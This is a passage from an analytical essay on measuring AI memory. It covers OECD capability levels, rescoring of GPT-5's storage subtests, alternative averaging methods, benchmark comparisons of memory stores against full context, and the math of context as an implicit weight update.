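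When both sides have notes, the test still measures memory by DeepMind's definition, because each side has kept track of the words. But it barely distinguishes one system from another, because copying 20 words and reading them back is too easy. To make the results more informative, the tester might scatter the words through a week of conversations, replace some of them along the way, limit the size of the notebook, and ask for the current list. People and AI systems would then have to decide what to record, correct old entries and find the right ones later. Those skills are useful for an assistant with product memory, and a test without notes wouldn't measure them.

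### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a third approach. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025 as a trial version, rate AI on nine scales of five levels each. One scale, by Christian Lebiere, covers knowledge, learning and memory together. Raters currently apply it by analysing what kinds of information a system's design allows it to store, retrieve and learn, whereas DeepMind would give the system tasks and ignore its design.

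| Level | What systems at this level do | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store structured records and retrieve them exactly | Accounts, schedules |
| 2 | Search loosely organised information | Online shopping, travel planning |
| 3 | Learn meanings from massive datasets and apply them to new situations, but without learning in real time | Summarising, writing stories, programming |
| 4 | Learn step by step through interaction, and focus on gaps in their own knowledge | Household tasks, support for elderly people |
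| 5 | Combine different kinds of knowledge, learning and memory, and adapt in real time | Scientific research, arguing legal cases |

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places language models at level 3, based on the state of the art in November 2024. To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of what that level describes. Language models qualified through abilities such as generalising from stored knowledge. The experts found no AI agent with the abilities required for level 4, such as learning incrementally through interaction.

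A language model can reach level 3, the middle of this scale, entirely on what it learned in training, so that rating doesn't mean it can remember an address from Monday to Wednesday. Hendrycks and colleagues count knowledge from training separately from storage. The same kind of model can therefore get a rating of 3 out of 5 and a score of 0 out of 10 without any disagreement about what it can do.

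The OECD also leaves the status of product memory unclear. ChatGPT already had saved memories by September 2024, but the commentary on this scale doesn't mention them. On the scale for social interaction, the experts credited GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with "strong social memory skills", yet they listed AI's limited social memory as a remaining problem. The level descriptions also don't make clear what a harness adds. Exact record-keeping belongs to level 1 and searching to level 2, so a language model with a searchable database combines features of the three lowest levels. It gets closer to level 4 only if saving information to a file, such as a new address, counts as learning through interaction.

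That judgement could affect more than the memory score. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* used the levels to suggest which jobs AI would affect soon. Jobs with tasks at levels 2 and 3 were the most likely to be affected, while those that required level 4 were unlikely to be affected by the systems of the time. *The OECD AI exposure measure* calculates the gap between AI's levels and the demands of each occupation. If raters began to count saved files as learning and therefore moved a system up to level 4, the gap would narrow for occupations that demand that level, even though the software had not changed.

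## How far does the score move when the boundary moves?

Giving GPT-5 credit for text that a memory store could retrieve would raise its total from 57 to about 63. A perfect storage score would raise it only to 67, because storage is worth 10 of the 100 points. The change is modest when the ten ability scores are added together, but with a geometric mean, the same credit would raise GPT-5's score from 0 to 58.

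### The nine subtests under four boundaries

The table rescores the nine storage subtests for GPT-5 as it stood in October 2025. Only the weights-only column is based on published results. Hendrycks and colleagues reported zero for all three kinds of memory, so every subtest must be zero. The reason in each row is that GPT-5's weights did not change.

The other three columns illustrate the credit a system would probably get under each boundary. They assume a model that reads text and images but writes only text, like the developer version of GPT-5. In the model-with-context column, the tester has put the earlier material back into the context window. The product column relies on ChatGPT's saved memories and chat history, and the harness column assumes a text-only store that saves and finds everything it should.

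| Subtest (points) | Weights-only | Model-with-context, material put back | Product | Harness, text-only store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal association (2) | 0 | 0–2: faces can go back in, voices can't | 0: memory keeps words, not faces or voices | 0: the store has the same limit |
| Personalisation adherence (1) | 0 | 1: the instruction is in view | 1: saved memories exist for this | 1: the software can supply preferences every time |
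| Procedural association (1) | 0 | 1: the steps are in view | 0–1: ChatGPT may save only an outline | 1: the procedure's name is a good search query |
| Story recall (1) | 0 | 1: the whole story is in view | 0–1: a summary may keep enough of the plot | 1: the store holds all 3,000 words |
| Movie recall (1) | 0 | 0: the model can't take in video | 0: memory keeps no film | 0: the store keeps no film |
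| Episodic context recall (1) | 0 | 1: the conversations are in view, in order | 0–1: chat history was unreliable on details | 1: the store holds dated transcripts |
| Short sequence recall (1) | 0 | 1: the model can copy the text | 0–1: ChatGPT may save a phone number, but probably not a proof | 1: the exact text comes back |
| Set recall (1) | 0 | 1: the list is in view | 0–1: losing three words out of 20 means failure | 1: the whole list comes back |
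| Design recall (1) | 0 | 0–1: the diagram is in view, but the model must redraw it in code | 0: memory keeps no picture | 0: the store keeps no picture |
| **Storage total** | **0** | **6–9** | **1–6** | **6** |
| **GPT-5's overall total** | **57** | **63–66** | **58–63** | **63** |

The product column has the widest range because so much depended on what ChatGPT saved. Even its one firm point holds only if ChatGPT added the preference to its saved list, and a strict grader might want to see that happen several times before awarding the point.

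The split between six text subtests and three others is also less exact than it looks. Set recall includes a slideshow of pictures, but a system with a text store could pass it by writing down "kettle, umbrella, bicycle" as it watched. Cross-modal association includes a text-only item in which the system learns about several fictional people and must later answer questions such as "Who is the botanist?" A text store would handle that item easily, but the same 2 points also cover voices, faces and cartoon aliens, and a written description is a poor basis for recognising a face. In one design item, the grader compares markup (code that describes a drawing) with the original. A system that wrote the diagram as markup on the first day could keep it as text and might earn a seventh point.

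A tester could instead attach a store that keeps images, audio and video. If the model could process all three, storage could reach 10 and the total 67. To raise the total further, the tester would have to change the rules for another ability. For example, allowing web search on the factual questions that GPT-5 failed could add up to 4 points for retrieval, but those points would have nothing to do with keeping information from an earlier session.

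### The new session keeps the context score at zero

The model-with-context column shows 6 to 9 points only because the tester has put the material back into the context. The protocol as written calls for a new session, which makes the total in that column 0. A larger window or a shorter delay wouldn't help. If the tester showed GPT-5 a phone number and opened a new session a minute later, GPT-5 could only guess the number.

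In October 2025, two days of filler at the pace of ordinary speech would have exceeded GPT-5's context window even in a single session. The largest windows are now about five times as big, so a model could hold the same filler and answer from one long session. For delays of that length, a long-context model now scores zero because of the new-session rule.

When the tester does put the material back, the amount matters. If the tester pastes only the limerick, directly above the request to reproduce it, the model just has to copy five lines, because the tester has already found them. If the tester pastes everything from the two days, the model has to find the limerick itself. This is much closer to a memory test, but it needs a very large context window.

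### How many tokens are two days' worth?

Someone who read 250 words a minute without sleeping would get through 720,000 words in 48 hours and about 2.5 million in a week, which is a high estimate of how much text could fill the delay.

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the part of the system that cuts text into pieces. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million tokens as about 750,000 words on the company's older models and about 555,000 on its newer ones. The table uses both rates.

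| Filler | Words | Tokens, older rate | Tokens, newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech at 150 words a minute, two 16-hour days | 288,000 | 0.38 million | 0.52 million |
| Speech at the same pace, seven 16-hour days | 1.0 million | 1.3 million | 1.8 million |
| Nonstop reading, 48 hours | 720,000 | 0.96 million | 1.3 million |
| Nonstop reading, one week | 2.5 million | 3.4 million | 4.5 million |

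The leading models of November 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that figure for Anthropic's model, and EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) gives it for Google's. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's model, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

Two days of talk would therefore fit, but nonstop reading would fill Claude's window after about 37 hours and reach Astra's input limit after about 46 hours at the older rate. A week's worth is too long on all of these estimates. That affects personalisation adherence, one of the procedural items and the request to summarise conversations from a week ago. To put the history back for those, a tester would have to shorten it, and would then be deciding what the model remembers.

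Users of the same product can also have different context limits. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists windows from 200,000 tokens for some older models to a million for the newest, so a long conversation might fit in one subscriber's window but not another's.

The expense that Hendrycks and colleagues objected to is now small for a test, but not for everyday use. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a full window costs $8 each time the tester submits it. OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, which brings Astra's maximum input to almost $15. An assistant that reread a full window for each of 50 messages a day would cost $400 a day at Claude's list price. Caching, in which the provider keeps the processed text for reuse, greatly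 reduces that cost, and Artificial Analysis lists a 98% discount on cached text.

Video needs far more tokens than text. Anand's *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes the rates in Google's documentation as of 2025. Gemini took one frame per second at 258 tokens and added 32 tokens per second for sound, or about 300 tokens a second with the accompanying labels. Nonstop reading uses only 6 to 8 tokens a second. At the video rate, a million-token window holds about 55 minutes. A two-hour film needs about 2.2 million tokens, so the film in the movie-recall test would overflow the window before the delay began. Two full days of video would take about 52 million tokens.

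PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* describes a newer Gemini mode, reported in September 2026, that uses up to 88% fewer tokens. With an 88% reduction, the film would need about 260,000 tokens and the two days about 6 million. But the mode searches the video and goes back to selected parts, so it resembles retrieval from an external store more than a film held in the context window. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra don't accept video, so a tester would have to give them still pictures and a transcript.

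A current model's context window can hold most or all of "48 hours' worth of experiences" if the phrase means text, but no current window is nearly large enough if it means what a person sees and hears in two days.

### The same credit under a different average

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten ability scores. A geometric mean would instead be the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero would make it zero.

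GPT-5's scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, with the 0 for storage. If the storage score is s and the other nine stay the same, the geometric mean is about 38.6 × s^0.1. The table compares this with three other ways of combining the scores.

| Method | Storage at 0 | Storage at 10 | Storage at 60 | Storage at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 58 | 63 | 67 |
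| Geometric mean | 0 | 49 | 58 | 61 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 37 | 53 | 55 |
| Coherence-based measure | 23 | 48 | 58 | 61 |

Each storage point adds one point to the total under the arithmetic mean, but under the geometric mean the first adds 49 points, the next five together add about 9, and the last four about 3. A grader who accepts one phone number from ChatGPT's saved memories as a pass on short sequence recall therefore raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 49. The same decision would leave GPT-4 at 0, because it also scored zero on reasoning, images and sound.

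The last row of the table uses the method of *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Its premise is that general intelligence requires adequate ability across the board, so excellent mathematics shouldn't make up for having no memory. To avoid settling on one degree of strictness, the method averages over a range of them, using a formula with an adjustable exponent p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

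With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. For a system with just two abilities, scored at 90 and 10, the result is 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 and 18 at p = −1. The final measure is the average height of the curve as p runs from −1 to 1:

Coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ Mₚ dp

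GPT-5's published result is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. The 24% figure uses the earlier total of 58. With a total of 57, it would be about 23%.

The paper replaces each zero with 0.000001, which it describes as a minimal detectable competence. Without this replacement, the formula would divide by zero when p is negative. The size of the replacement's effect depends on the scale of the scores, which has nothing to do with GPT-5's abilities. The paper reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 instead of 0, and that figure fits a calculation in which the scores are fractions of 1. On the 0 to 100 scale that the paper's formula specifies, the same replacement gives a geometric mean of about 10. The coherence score changes by a point or less between the two scales.

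Even so, a single zero removes most of a system's coherence score, because the curve stays close to zero over almost all of the negative half of the range. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero for storage would get 90 from the arithmetic mean but about 38 from this measure. A severe penalty makes sense if the system can't retain anything, because many tasks depend on memory. But it also makes the result very sensitive to whether the zero is right. That depends on where the boundary is drawn, and the paper takes the zero as given.

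The paper supports the 24% by citing similarly low results on difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a different test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because percentages from unrelated tests can easily be close by chance and the puzzles don't require anything from an earlier session. Connecting a memory store could raise GPT-5's coherence score from 23 to 58 without changing its puzzle scores, and the two would no longer be close.

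The paper also works through a hypothetical model, labelled "GPT-6?", that raises GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30 and keeps its other scores the same. By the same formula, the coherence score rises to about 54. A storage score of 30 means 3 points out of 10, which is within the range GPT-5 itself might score under the product boundary, so "GPT-6?" could simply be GPT-5 with ChatGPT's memory switched on.

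The score also depends on whether the grader averages the three kinds of memory or the nine subtests. The paper's geometric mean for storage combines the three kinds. Suppose a text-only store passes the six text subtests and fails the other three. It scores 50% for associative memory and 67% each for meaningful and verbatim memory, which gives a weighted geometric mean of 59, close to the ordinary average of 60. If the grader instead applies the formula to the nine subtests separately, the three failures reduce the score to 0.4 for the same answers.

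## What happens when only the place of storage changes?

The harness scores in the previous section are based on the assumption that the store saves and finds everything it should, but real stores fall well short of that. To measure the shortfall, researchers give a model the same conversations and questions several times and change only where the software keeps the conversations.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments in *Harness the Memory*, with 11 memory methods and three models. On one test of conversational memory, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.379 with an adapter, 0.589 with the full transcript in its context window and 0.648 with an external store organised as a graph. On a longer test, it scored 0.250 with the adapter, 0.120 with the full transcript and 0.537 with the external store. The full transcript came last there because most of it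 did not fit in the window, so that result is poor evidence about long context in general.

### The conversations and the questions

The shorter test is LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024. Its ten two-person conversations span up to 35 sessions each and average about 16,000 tokens. Of its 1,986 questions, 1,540 have an answer in the conversation. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) breaks these down: 841 ask for a single fact, 282 require facts from several places, 321 concern dates or order, and 96 also need general knowledge. The other 446 are trick questions about things the speakers never said, and the correct response is that the conversation doesn't contain the answer.

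LongMemEval uses conversations between a user and an assistant. According to *MemFit* (2026), each of the 500 questions in the standard version, LongMemEval-S, has its own history of about 48 sessions and 115,000 tokens. The relevant sessions are scattered among filler. Thirty questions ask about things the user never mentioned. Others ask for the current value of something that has changed, just as a delivery form requires the new address after a user moves to Alder Road.

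Huang and colleagues also call their longer test LongMemEval-S, but they took it from a collection called MemoryAgentBench. That version joins the histories into five dialogues and has 300 questions about them. Each dialogue is about 355,000 tokens long, about three times the length of a history in the standard version.

In both tests the software processes the whole conversation before the first question. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then compares each answer with a reference answer, and the score is the share of answers it marks correct.

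### Ten stores, one small model

These are the results for Qwen3-8B. The eleventh method stores strategies from past attempts at a task, so it doesn't apply to conversations.

| Store | How it works | LoCoMo | Longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword index | Finds messages that share words with the question | 0.470 | 0.480 |
| Embedding index | Finds messages similar in meaning to the question | 0.561 | 0.478 |
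| Gist index | Keeps a one-sentence summary of each page, from which a model picks pages to reread | 0.562 | 0.495 |
| Linked notes | A model writes a note on each message and links related notes | 0.545 | 0.430 |
| Graph | A model extracts people, things and their relations, and software searches these and the original text | 0.648 | 0.537 |
| Summary tree | Groups messages and summarises them at several levels | 0.556 | 0.507 |
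| Skill bundles | A model condenses the history into a few entries and supplies all of them every time | 0.509 | 0.490 |
| Adapter | Trains extra weights on questions and answers drawn from the conversation | 0.379 | 0.250 |
| Full context | Supplies the transcript, without the oldest part if it is too long | 0.589 | 0.120 |
| Selected episodes | Keeps a quarter of the text, grouped into episodes, and supplies the best match | 0.307 | 0.090 |

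Repeat runs can differ by up to 0.02, so the embedding index, the gist index, the summary tree and the linked notes are practically tied on LoCoMo. The graph leads by more than 0.02, and it also came first on both tests with the two bigger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-26B. With those models, full context nearly caught up with the graph on LoCoMo, scoring 0.669 against 0.683 with Qwen3-32B and 0.688 against 0.719 with Gemma.

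Huang and colleagues kept the prompt, the grader and the helper model the same. But they took each method's settings from its original design, so the methods also differ in how much text they give the model. On LoCoMo, the embedding index returned about 450 tokens per question and the graph about 3,000. When the researchers raised the number of retrieved entries from 1 to 20, every store they tried scored higher on LoCoMo. Some of the graph's lead may therefore come from the extra text.

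### Why full context collapsed

A LoCoMo conversation fits in Qwen3-8B's window, but a dialogue of 355,000 tokens doesn't, so the software cut off the oldest part. The paper's token counts suggest that only about 32,000 tokens per question reached the two Qwen models, which is 9% of the dialogue. (The full-context total is 1.9 million tokens, apparently for the 60 questions on one dialogue.)

If the answers are spread evenly, a model that receives the last 9% of a dialogue has the evidence for about one question in eleven. A score of 0.120 is close to that, and a few correct refusals or guesses would account for the difference. The bigger models also scored low, with Qwen3-32B at 0.190 and Gemma at 0.110.

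If a tester counts the model and its context window as the system, 0.120 is a fair score for this model with this history. The score doesn't apply to systems with million-token windows, which could hold the whole dialogue almost three times.

### How long the answers took

Huang and colleagues measured the wait for an answer. They also divided the time for the whole test, including building the store, by the number of questions. Both figures are in seconds per question for Qwen3-8B on four high-end graphics processors.

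| Store | LoCoMo, wait | LoCoMo, everything | Longer test, wait | Longer test, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword index | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Embedding index | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Adapter | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 51.5 |
| Full context | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Linked notes | 0.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 225.7 |
| Graph | 20.7 | 27.8 | 8.5 | 187.2 |

An adapter answers as quickly as a keyword index, because the model has no extra text to read, but someone has to train it first. On the longer test, the adapter took more than four hours in total, and the keyword index took nine minutes. The linked notes took almost 19 hours, nearly all of it spent writing notes, and scored lower than the keyword index.

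The times in the "everything" columns depend on how many questions follow each conversation. If an assistant answered ten times as many questions from the same notes, the writing time per question would fall to a tenth. The full-context times on the longer test are also too low to represent long context, because the model read only a fraction of the dialogue. On LoCoMo, where the model read all of it, users waited about eight times as long with full context as with the embedding index.

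### How much of 0.379 is memory?

A model that has kept nothing can still get some answers right. It may guess correctly, and "I don't know" is the correct answer when the question is about something nobody mentioned. The multiple-choice version of LoCoMo in *Recalling Too Well* (2026) has ten options per question, so blind guessing would score about 10%. To know how much a store contributes, a tester needs the no-memory baseline, which is the same model's score without any of the earlier material.

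Huang and colleagues ran that baseline on LoCoMo but show the result only as a line on a chart, without a number. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives baseline scores for two other models. Without memory, Qwen-3.5-9B scored 0.062 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.056 on the standard LongMemEval. A model that declined every question would score 0.06, because 30 of the 500 questions call for a refusal. Little of a score of 0.25 or 0.5 on that test is therefore due to luck.

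LoCoMo scores are harder to interpret. Without memory, Fan and colleagues' two models scored only 0.010 and 0.005 on almost the full set of questions. A model that declined every question could score 0.22 if the grader accepted refusals on the 446 trick questions, so their grader evidently gave little or no credit for refusals. Other researchers leave the trick questions out. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) does so because the scoring rule can reward a system for having lost information.

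Huang and colleagues left the trick questions in. The adapter's score of 0.379 amounts to about 753 correct answers. Its accuracy on the 1,540 real questions could be anywhere from 20% (307 correct), if it got all the trick questions right, to 49%, if it got none of them right. The published totals don't narrow that range.

The adapter does much worse on stricter measures. Fewer than 2% of its answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 16% for full context. On a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1, the adapter scored 0.099 and full context 0.342. Correct answers in different words would lower both measures, but so would refusals and wrong answers that GPT-4o-mini graded too generously. Three other OpenAI models agreed with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts 84% to 93% of the time, but nobody checked those verdicts against human graders.

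There is some evidence that the adapter contributed something of its own. Between them, full context and the linked notes correctly answered 74.6% of the LoCoMo questions. Adding the adapter's correct answers raised that to 82.5%, or about 157 more questions. These may be questions about facts that only the adapter retained, or trick questions that the other two methods got wrong.

### One way of training an adapter

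Huang and colleagues tested their adapter with one training method and two fairly small models. GPT-4o-mini read the conversation and wrote questions and answers about it, and the researchers trained a small LoRA adapter on the answers in a single pass. If GPT-4o-mini never wrote a question about the user's address, the adapter could not have learned it, and the problem would be the choice of training material, not the weights. Gemma couldn't use the adapter at all because of how it routes text through different parts of the network. Other methods, including newer ways of writing to weights, may do better.

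The same method looked better when the aim was to improve at a task rather than recall facts. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a model must follow instructions such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Each store started with records of 200 earlier attempts, half of them failures. Qwen3-32B completed 22.4% of 134 new chores with no memory, 21.6% with the keyword index, 29.9% with the adapter and 32.1% with a store of strategies distilled from the earlier attempts.

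The adapter's gain over no memory was only 10 chores, which is within the margin of error, and it didn't carry over to other cases. Qwen3-8B completed 3.0% of the chores with the adapter and 5.7% with no memory. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 programming problems, both models did slightly worse with the adapter than with no memory. Still, the ALFWorld result fits the idea that changing weights may work better for habits and skills than for addresses.

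Retrieving more also had the opposite effect on ALFWorld. When the software supplied five stored strategies instead of one, Qwen3-32B completed about seven percentage points fewer chores. More retrieved text helps on LoCoMo because the answer is somewhere in it. A model doing chores has to attend to its current surroundings, and old records distract it from them.

### When the whole history fits

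Full context failed on the longer test, but two other studies found that long context does not always lose to purpose-built memory. Both used the standard LongMemEval histories, with models that could take in the whole transcript.

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared full context with Mem0, an open-source system that extracts short facts from a conversation and retrieves the 20 most relevant for each question. GPT-5-mini answered the questions in both cases. Fan and colleagues tested Mem0 and several other systems, including their own, StateMem, which keeps a list of current facts and marks those that later statements have replaced.

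| Test and answering model | Full context | Mem0 | StateMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, GPT-5-mini | 0.824 | 0.490 | Not tested |
| LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.666 | 0.594 | 0.656 |
| LongMemEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.550 | 0.566 | 0.580 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-5-mini | 0.929 | 0.577 | Not tested |
| LoCoMo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.587 | 0.462 | 0.592 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.612 | 0.481 | 0.566 |

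With GPT-5-mini, full context scored 33 to 35 percentage points higher. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best memory system on LongMemEval was StateMem, which scored 0.010 below full context. That gap is 5 questions out of 500 in a single run, so the two effectively tied. Only the smallest model scored higher on LongMemEval with a memory system than with full context, and the difference was small.

Mem0 scored lower than full context mainly because it discarded details. It reduced histories of about 102,000 tokens, by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's count, to an average of 2,909. For a question about how many days had passed between two museum visits, Mem0 had kept only that the user was interested in "art-themed day trips", and the model answered 0 days. With the full transcript, it correctly answered 7. The gap was much smaller on a third test, PersonaMem v2, which covers lasting preferences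 and habits, because preferences can usually be stored as short facts. GPT-5-mini scored 69.8% on that test with full context and 62.5% with Mem0.

A model can score poorly even when the whole transcript fits in its window. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit gave the same LongMemEval transcripts to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it scored only 48.2%. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 19.2% and 38.0% on LongMemEval with full context. A Mistral model scored lowest, though it reached 66.4% when it received only recent context, while a Qwen model scored 9.0% with recent context. A "long context" score therefore largely measures how well a particular model reads long text.

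### Facts that change

A complete transcript contains both the user's old and new addresses, and an external store may too. Fan and colleagues call it "state drift" when the right information is in the context window but the model answers from an outdated or incomplete version of it.

In one example, a user mentions in passing a 1-gallon fish tank set up for a friend's child, and later talks about a 5-gallon tank and, at length, a new 20-gallon one. When the user asks how many tanks there are, including the one for the friend's child, the model answers two instead of three. The example comes from a version of LongMemEval that supplies only the relevant sessions, so a failed search can't explain the error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 such questions, and judges from two model families agreed that 16 of the failures were drift. Human annotators, on a small sample of failures, applied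 the drift label less often than the judge did.

Fan and colleagues tested for drift directly by writing 234 conversations in which prices, plans or rules change and an outdated value is a tempting answer. The shorter conversations are only about 3,000 tokens long. DeepSeek-V4-Flash nevertheless scored 0.149 with the full transcript, compared with 0.177 using Mem0, 0.205 using an embedding index and 0.363 using StateMem. The best full-context result was 0.277, from GPT-5.4-Nano. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that StateMem's design mirrors the traps in their test, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere.

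A follow-up experiment on 60 of the conversations suggests that the transcript itself wasn't the obstacle. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the transcript and some retrieved passages, and told to write out how each relevant value had changed before answering. It got 68% to 75% right, depending on which system supplied the passages. With the same text in the window but a more general instruction to take notes first, it got 43% to 57%.

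Retrieving facts from a store has the same problem. *TEPA* (2026) argues that similarity, recency and a larger context are all weak signals of whether a fact is still true. It proposes filing facts under keys, such as "home address", and moving the old entry to an archive when a new one contradicts it. A search then finds only the new address, Alder Road. This works for single facts, but questions that depend on a chain of facts, or on very long contexts, still need better retrieval.

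An append-only store, which adds new facts and never retires old ones, can leave a user worse off than no memory would. If the user has moved, the assistant may use the old address, whereas an assistant with no address on file would have to ask for one. Mem0 made a similar mistake in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's tests. A user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but Mem0 supplied the older figure and the model repeated it.

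Losing old text can even raise a model's score. Huang and colleagues tested the models on lists of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones. As the lists grew from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B's full-context score rose from 0.27 to 0.48. At 262,000 tokens the list no longer fitted in the context window, so the software cut off the oldest part, which contained many of the outdated facts.

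### What it costs to reread everything

With full context, the user pays for the whole transcript at every question. With Mem0, the user pays once to extract the facts and then a little for each question. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit worked out both costs for a history of about 102,000 tokens, using OpenAI's prices and a 90% discount for caching. For N questions, their figures come to approximately:

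Full context: $0.0265 + $0.0036 × (N − 1)

Mem0: $0.0437 + $0.0013 × N

Full context is cheaper at first, because extracting the facts costs more than reading the transcript once. Mem0 becomes cheaper at the tenth question, and after 20 questions it has cost 7.0 cents, compared with 9.5 cents for full context. The break-even point changes little with the length of the history, falling from 13 questions at 30,000 tokens to 9 at 500,000.

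The caching discount matters much more. Cached text expires, and a user who asks one question on Monday and the next on Wednesday may have to pay full price for both. Without the discount, Mem0 would be cheaper from the second question on.

These totals count right and wrong answers equally. At the accuracies that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured on LongMemEval, 20 questions would produce about 16 correct answers with full context and 10 with Mem0. Each correct answer would cost 0.57 cents with full context and 0.71 cents with Mem0. By that measure, Mem0 becomes cheaper only at about the 37th question. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit call Mem0's loss of accuracy "modest", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 33 points.

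A store doesn't have to take much computation or time to build, though. On LoCoMo, Huang and colleagues found that Mem0 made almost 9,000 extra model calls and took nearly 12 hours, while the keyword index made none and took about ten minutes. They left Mem0 out of the main comparison, partly because it needed so much computation and time, and partly because it also decides which facts to add, change and delete, so it changes more than where they are stored.

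### Is long context too costly, and does it fail over time?

Hendrycks and colleagues objected that long context is expensive, strains the model's attention and breaks down over days or weeks. The evidence supports the first objection for frequently used assistants, although some stores cost even more. It partly supports the second. In *MemOps* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the relevant evidence was close together and 66.3% when it was part of a long context.

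A transcript fails once it outgrows the context window. *DeferMem* (2026) reports that LongMemEval-M, a longer version of LongMemEval, has about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens per history. Even a million-token window could hold only two thirds of that. An external store can keep all of it, but it then has to find the right passage and identify which facts are out of date.

Most of these tests use questions about a finished conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues were also concerned with work that builds up over several sessions. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of work with MemoryArena, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Qwen3-8B solved 9 of 40 mathematics tasks with full context, 8 with linked notes, 4 with the adapter and 6 with the test's own keyword search. On 270 travel-planning tasks, every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0%. Full context didn't do clearly worse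 than the other methods here, but the numbers are small and the model failed most tasks with every method.

None of these experiments used the leading models of November 2026. Their most capable models include GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025 that scored 79.0% with long context in *MemOps*. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B scored 34 points apart when given the same LongMemEval transcripts, so full-context scores from these models don't show how newer models would score.

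## Is there a sharp line between weights and context?

The experiments so far treat an adapter, a transcript and an external store as separate places, but the mathematical distinction is less sharp. For any one question, a model that has read some context computes the same thing as a model with slightly different weights and no context. Several recent designs also keep information in a form that is part weights and part context. A clearer distinction is whether anything remains after the text is gone, but a rule about weights doesn't reliably identify when that happens.

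### Context as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, attention gathers information from the context into a list of numbers, which a small ordinary network then processes. The first layer of that network multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, W.

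Suppose the layer receives the input a when the model sees only a question, and a + d when it also sees the context. With context, the output is

W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

To get the same output from a alone, W has to change by some matrix ΔW for which ΔW a = Wd. Provided a isn't zero, this one works:

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wd times aᵀa/‖a‖². Both aᵀa and ‖a‖² are the squared length of a, so the fraction equals 1 and the product is Wd. Other matrices also give Wd when multiplied by a, but Dherin and colleagues show that ΔW is the smallest such change.

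If W = [2 0; 1 1], with a semicolon between the rows, a = (1, 1) and d = (1, −1), then the output without context is Wa = (2, 2). Context changes the input to a + d = (2, 0) and the output to (4, 2). Since Wd = (2, 0) and ‖a‖² = 2, the weight update is ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ/‖a‖² = [1 1; 0 0], and the new weights are [3 1; 1 1]. Applied to the original input (1, 1), the new weights give (4, 2), the same output that the old weights gave with context.

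Real blocks also have connections that carry the input past a layer, which the full theorem handles with an extra vector. Dherin and colleagues found that the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million in a ten-layer transformer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to a block modelled on Google's Gemma.

### Why this isn't storage

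The weight change is only a description of the calculation. The computer never carries it out, which is why Dherin and colleagues call it "implicit". Such a change also exists for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so its existence alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

More importantly, ΔW depends on the question. Suppose a second question gives the layer the input (1, 2), and the context again adds d = (1, −1). The correct output is W(2, 1) = (4, 3), but the weights worked out for the first question give (5, 3). The second question needs its own change, [0.4 0.8; 0 0]. In this toy case, adding (2, 0) to every output would give the correct result for both questions, but in a real model attention draws different information from the context for each question, so d changes too. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025)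 shows that each position in a text has its own update, so no single weight change covers even one reply.

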